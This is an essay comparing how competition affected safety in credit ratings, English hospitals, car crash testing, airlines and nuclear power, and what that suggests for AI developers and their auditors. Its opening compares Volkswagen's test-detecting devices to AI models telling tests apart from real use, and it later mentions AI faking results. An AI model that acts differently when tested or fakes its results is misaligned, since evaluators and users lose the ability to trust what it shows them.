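Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing devices that detected when a car was probably in a laboratory test and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' on-road emissions with the competition they faced, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. AI models can also often distinguish tests from real use, though their developers may not have intended this.

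### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating grades how likely a company is to repay its debts. Companies pay for their own ratings, and investors use them for free. A company wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply, while an investor usually wants an accurate one.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

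Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, or one in nine after adjusting for each company's finances. The ratings were also less useful to investors as predictors of default. In one analysis, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

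Fitch chose which industries to expand into, so something else about those industries might explain the result. But Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. Accounting figures also predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch was strong as in others, so defaults don't seem to have been harder to foresee there.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gains $3 million by inflating a rating, and that there is a 10% chance of a default exposing it. If exposure would cost the agency $50 million in future profits, the expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the gain. If a new competitor has already reduced those profits to $20 million, the expected loss is $2 million, and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

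More competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P challenged the only established agency. They also cite evidence that competition makes stock analysts more accurate. Investors who use those analysts find out within months whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

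Who pays the newcomer may also matter. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that the quality of S&P's ratings improved after the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, began to cover the same companies. But investor-paid ratings are not inherently better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

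*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also finds that regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

The outside auditors that AI developers promised to use in September 2026 would have the same conflict of interest if the developers chose and paid them. Feedback could be even slower than for bonds, since an auditor who wrongly approves a precaution against a very rare disaster may never learn of the mistake. On this evidence, competition between auditors could make them more lenient.

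### Heart attacks in English hospitals

England's National Health Service introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. The first time, from 1991, public bodies and some family doctors bought care for their patients from competing hospitals and could negotiate the price. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that heart-attack patients died at higher rates in hospitals that faced more competition. Waiting times, however, fell.

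The timing supports the idea that competition caused the deaths. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and after 1997 discouraged it. An earlier version of the study, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), compared hospitals by how many others were within a 30-minute drive. The difference in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was greatest around 1995. Over the whole period, the additional deaths associated with competition more than cancelled out the gains from better medical technology.

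From 2006, the government set the price of each treatment and let patients choose their hospital. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compares areas where hospitals could easily compete with areas where they couldn't, before and after the reform. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary of the working paper, reports that patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and left hospital sooner, and that their treatment cost no more.

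*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about deaths from heart attacks. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, the death rate fell by an additional 0.31 percentage points a year, from an average of about 14%. Over three years, that would be nearly one fewer death per 100 patients.

The change in pricing helps explain why the result reversed. Suppose an improvement in care costs a hospital £200,000 a year and attracts 300 more patients if the hospital has competitors nearby but only 50 if it doesn't.

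| Price of treatment | Gain per additional patient | Value of the improvement with competitors | Value without competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed well above cost | £1,000 | £300,000 | £50,000 |
| Competitors undercut one another | £200 | £60,000 | Depends on the price a lone hospital can charge |

The improvement pays for itself only in the first row, and only where the hospital has competitors. A fixed price close to the cost of treatment would remove the incentive. The table also assumes that whoever chooses the hospital notices the improvement, which buyers in the 1990s mostly couldn't do. Propper, Burgess and Green note in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* that hospitals' death rates weren't public until 1999. Waiting times were visible, so hospitals had a reason to shorten them even if care that nobody measured got worse.

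The studies can't show how much of the reversal was due to fixed prices, because the later reform also let patients choose their hospital, and patients had more information about hospitals. Heart attacks are also an odd test of patient choice because ambulance crews usually decide where the patient goes, an objection Allyson Pollock and colleagues raised in *The Lancet* in 2011. Economists use heart attacks because hospitals can't easily select the healthier patients, and they assume that a hospital that treats heart attacks well is better run in general. Propper and colleagues concede that competition in the 1990s could have improved other kinds of care.

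New York's emissions tests also had fixed prices, but competition there made safety worse. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers value, which was better treatment at hospitals and an easy pass at testing stations. AI developers set their own prices and often undercut one another, so for safety that buyers can't see, they more closely resemble English hospitals in the 1990s, which also competed on price.

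### Crash tests and hygiene grades

Car buyers want a car that will protect them in a crash, but they can't test it themselves. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, released its first results in 1997. The Rover 100, an old design, got one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it. Carmakers had complained that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did a few months later, and a Renault earned five in 2001.

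Carmakers also design for specific crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing crashes in which the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Many models did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating.

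Cars with better ratings do seem to protect people better in real crashes. The institute found that drivers of cars with a good rating in an older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one, though careful drivers may also be more likely to choose safer cars. Protection for pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them, improved more slowly. Euro NCAP at first rated pedestrian protection separately, then made it part of each car's overall score in 2009.

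The evidence on restaurants is weaker than it once seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that show a restaurant's hygiene grade at the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospitalizations for food-related illnesses fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of how publishing information can improve safety.

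In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used more complete data to challenge the 20% figure. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. They found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, but there is no longer good evidence that the grades reduced illness.

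Like the carmakers, AI developers may work only on what published tests measure. Their scores might also improve without much change in the actual harm from AI, which is harder to count than cases of food poisoning.

### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline passengers want to be safe, but crashes are too rare for them to tell which airline is safest. Suppose two airlines each make 500,000 flights a year. One has a fatal accident every 2 million flights on average, and the other every 4 million. In about 69% of years neither airline has a fatal accident, although one is twice as dangerous as the other. An airline that cuts maintenance can therefore save money for years before anybody notices.

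Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examines whether financial pressure affected safety at 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest for smaller airlines. But low profit isn't the same as strong competition. Competition increased greatly after the United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978, yet the accident rate continued to fall. Better aircraft and continued safety regulation may have outweighed any harm from the pressure on profits.

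The Boeing 737 MAX is a more detailed case of pressure from a close competitor. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with more fuel-efficient engines. American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft the following July. In August Boeing dropped the idea of an all-new aircraft and launched the MAX, which also put new engines on an existing design. In September 2020 a US House committee reported that there had been great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo and keep to the schedule.

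The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to play down the new software. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.

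Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

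Regulators then grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. So the market and regulators punished Boeing severely, but only after two crashes. Airbus faced the same competitive pressure and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo, so competition alone doesn't explain what Boeing did. The committee also blamed poor engineering assumptions, concealment and weak oversight.

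The Boeing case resembles AI development in that a company rushed to match a rival's product and the people responsible for checking it depended on the company. However, Boeing's regulator had the legal power to refuse approval before the aircraft carried any passengers, whereas most AI developers decide for themselves whether a new model is ready to release.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

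In two industries, companies tried to raise safety together after a disaster at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct on pollution and safety that every member had to accept. In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

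| | Responsible Care in its first years | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked the members | Mainly the members themselves | Visiting teams that included staff from other plants |
| Who saw the results | The association | The heads of all the utilities |
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory, not in practice | Embarrassment in front of peers, letters to a company's board, dearer insurance, and a regulator that could close the plant |

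Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They measured toxic emissions, adjusted for each plant's size and type. Companies that polluted more than comparable companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox think some companies joined to improve their image without doing what the programme required, since nobody would punish them for it.

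In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO's inspectors rated each plant and its president showed the ratings to the assembled chief executives at a yearly meeting. This didn't work on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which did too little despite years of complaints from INPO. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

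American reactors became more reliable in the 1980s, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Most utilities also had local monopolies at the time, so they didn't lose customers to other INPO members when they shared safety methods or stopped a plant for repairs.

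AI developers compete directly, so they don't have that freedom. The White House accord requires outside auditors, which Responsible Care didn't have at first, but it has no legal sanctions. If the auditors' findings stay within each company, developers won't face even the embarrassment that worked on most nuclear operators.

### Which conditions AI meets

Safety improved under different conditions in different industries. Crash ratings made cars safer even though the raters couldn't punish carmakers, and nuclear plants became safer without competing for customers. This table lists conditions that came before an improvement and compares them with two kinds of AI harm: everyday faults that hurt the user and large disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

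| Condition | Where it came before an improvement | Everyday AI faults | Large AI disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want the safety for themselves | Cars; English hospitals after 2006 | Mostly met | Hardly met |
| Outsiders publish comparable results | Cars | Partly met, through independent tests | Hardly met |
| Firms can't compete by cutting prices | English hospitals after 2006 | Not met | Not met |
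| Somebody can punish a careless firm before a disaster | Nuclear power | Partly met | Partly met, where laws apply |

For everyday faults, such as faked results, AI looks most like the car industry, because customers want to avoid these faults and independent tests compare the models. Competition should therefore help reduce them, at least those the tests cover. For large disasters, AI is closer to emissions testing and credit rating, because the paying customer gains little from precautions against them.

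These industries all survived their accidents and could learn from them. Boeing repaired the MAX, and nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island. None of the industries faced a hazard that could destroy all competitors at once. Nuclear power came closest, because another serious accident might have led the public to demand the closure of every American reactor. Rees called the operators hostages of each other for this reason. But the threat was to their business, and they organised only after an accident had made it clear. AI developers that face a disaster nobody would survive have to act before it happens, and these industries provide no evidence on whether competitors would do so.
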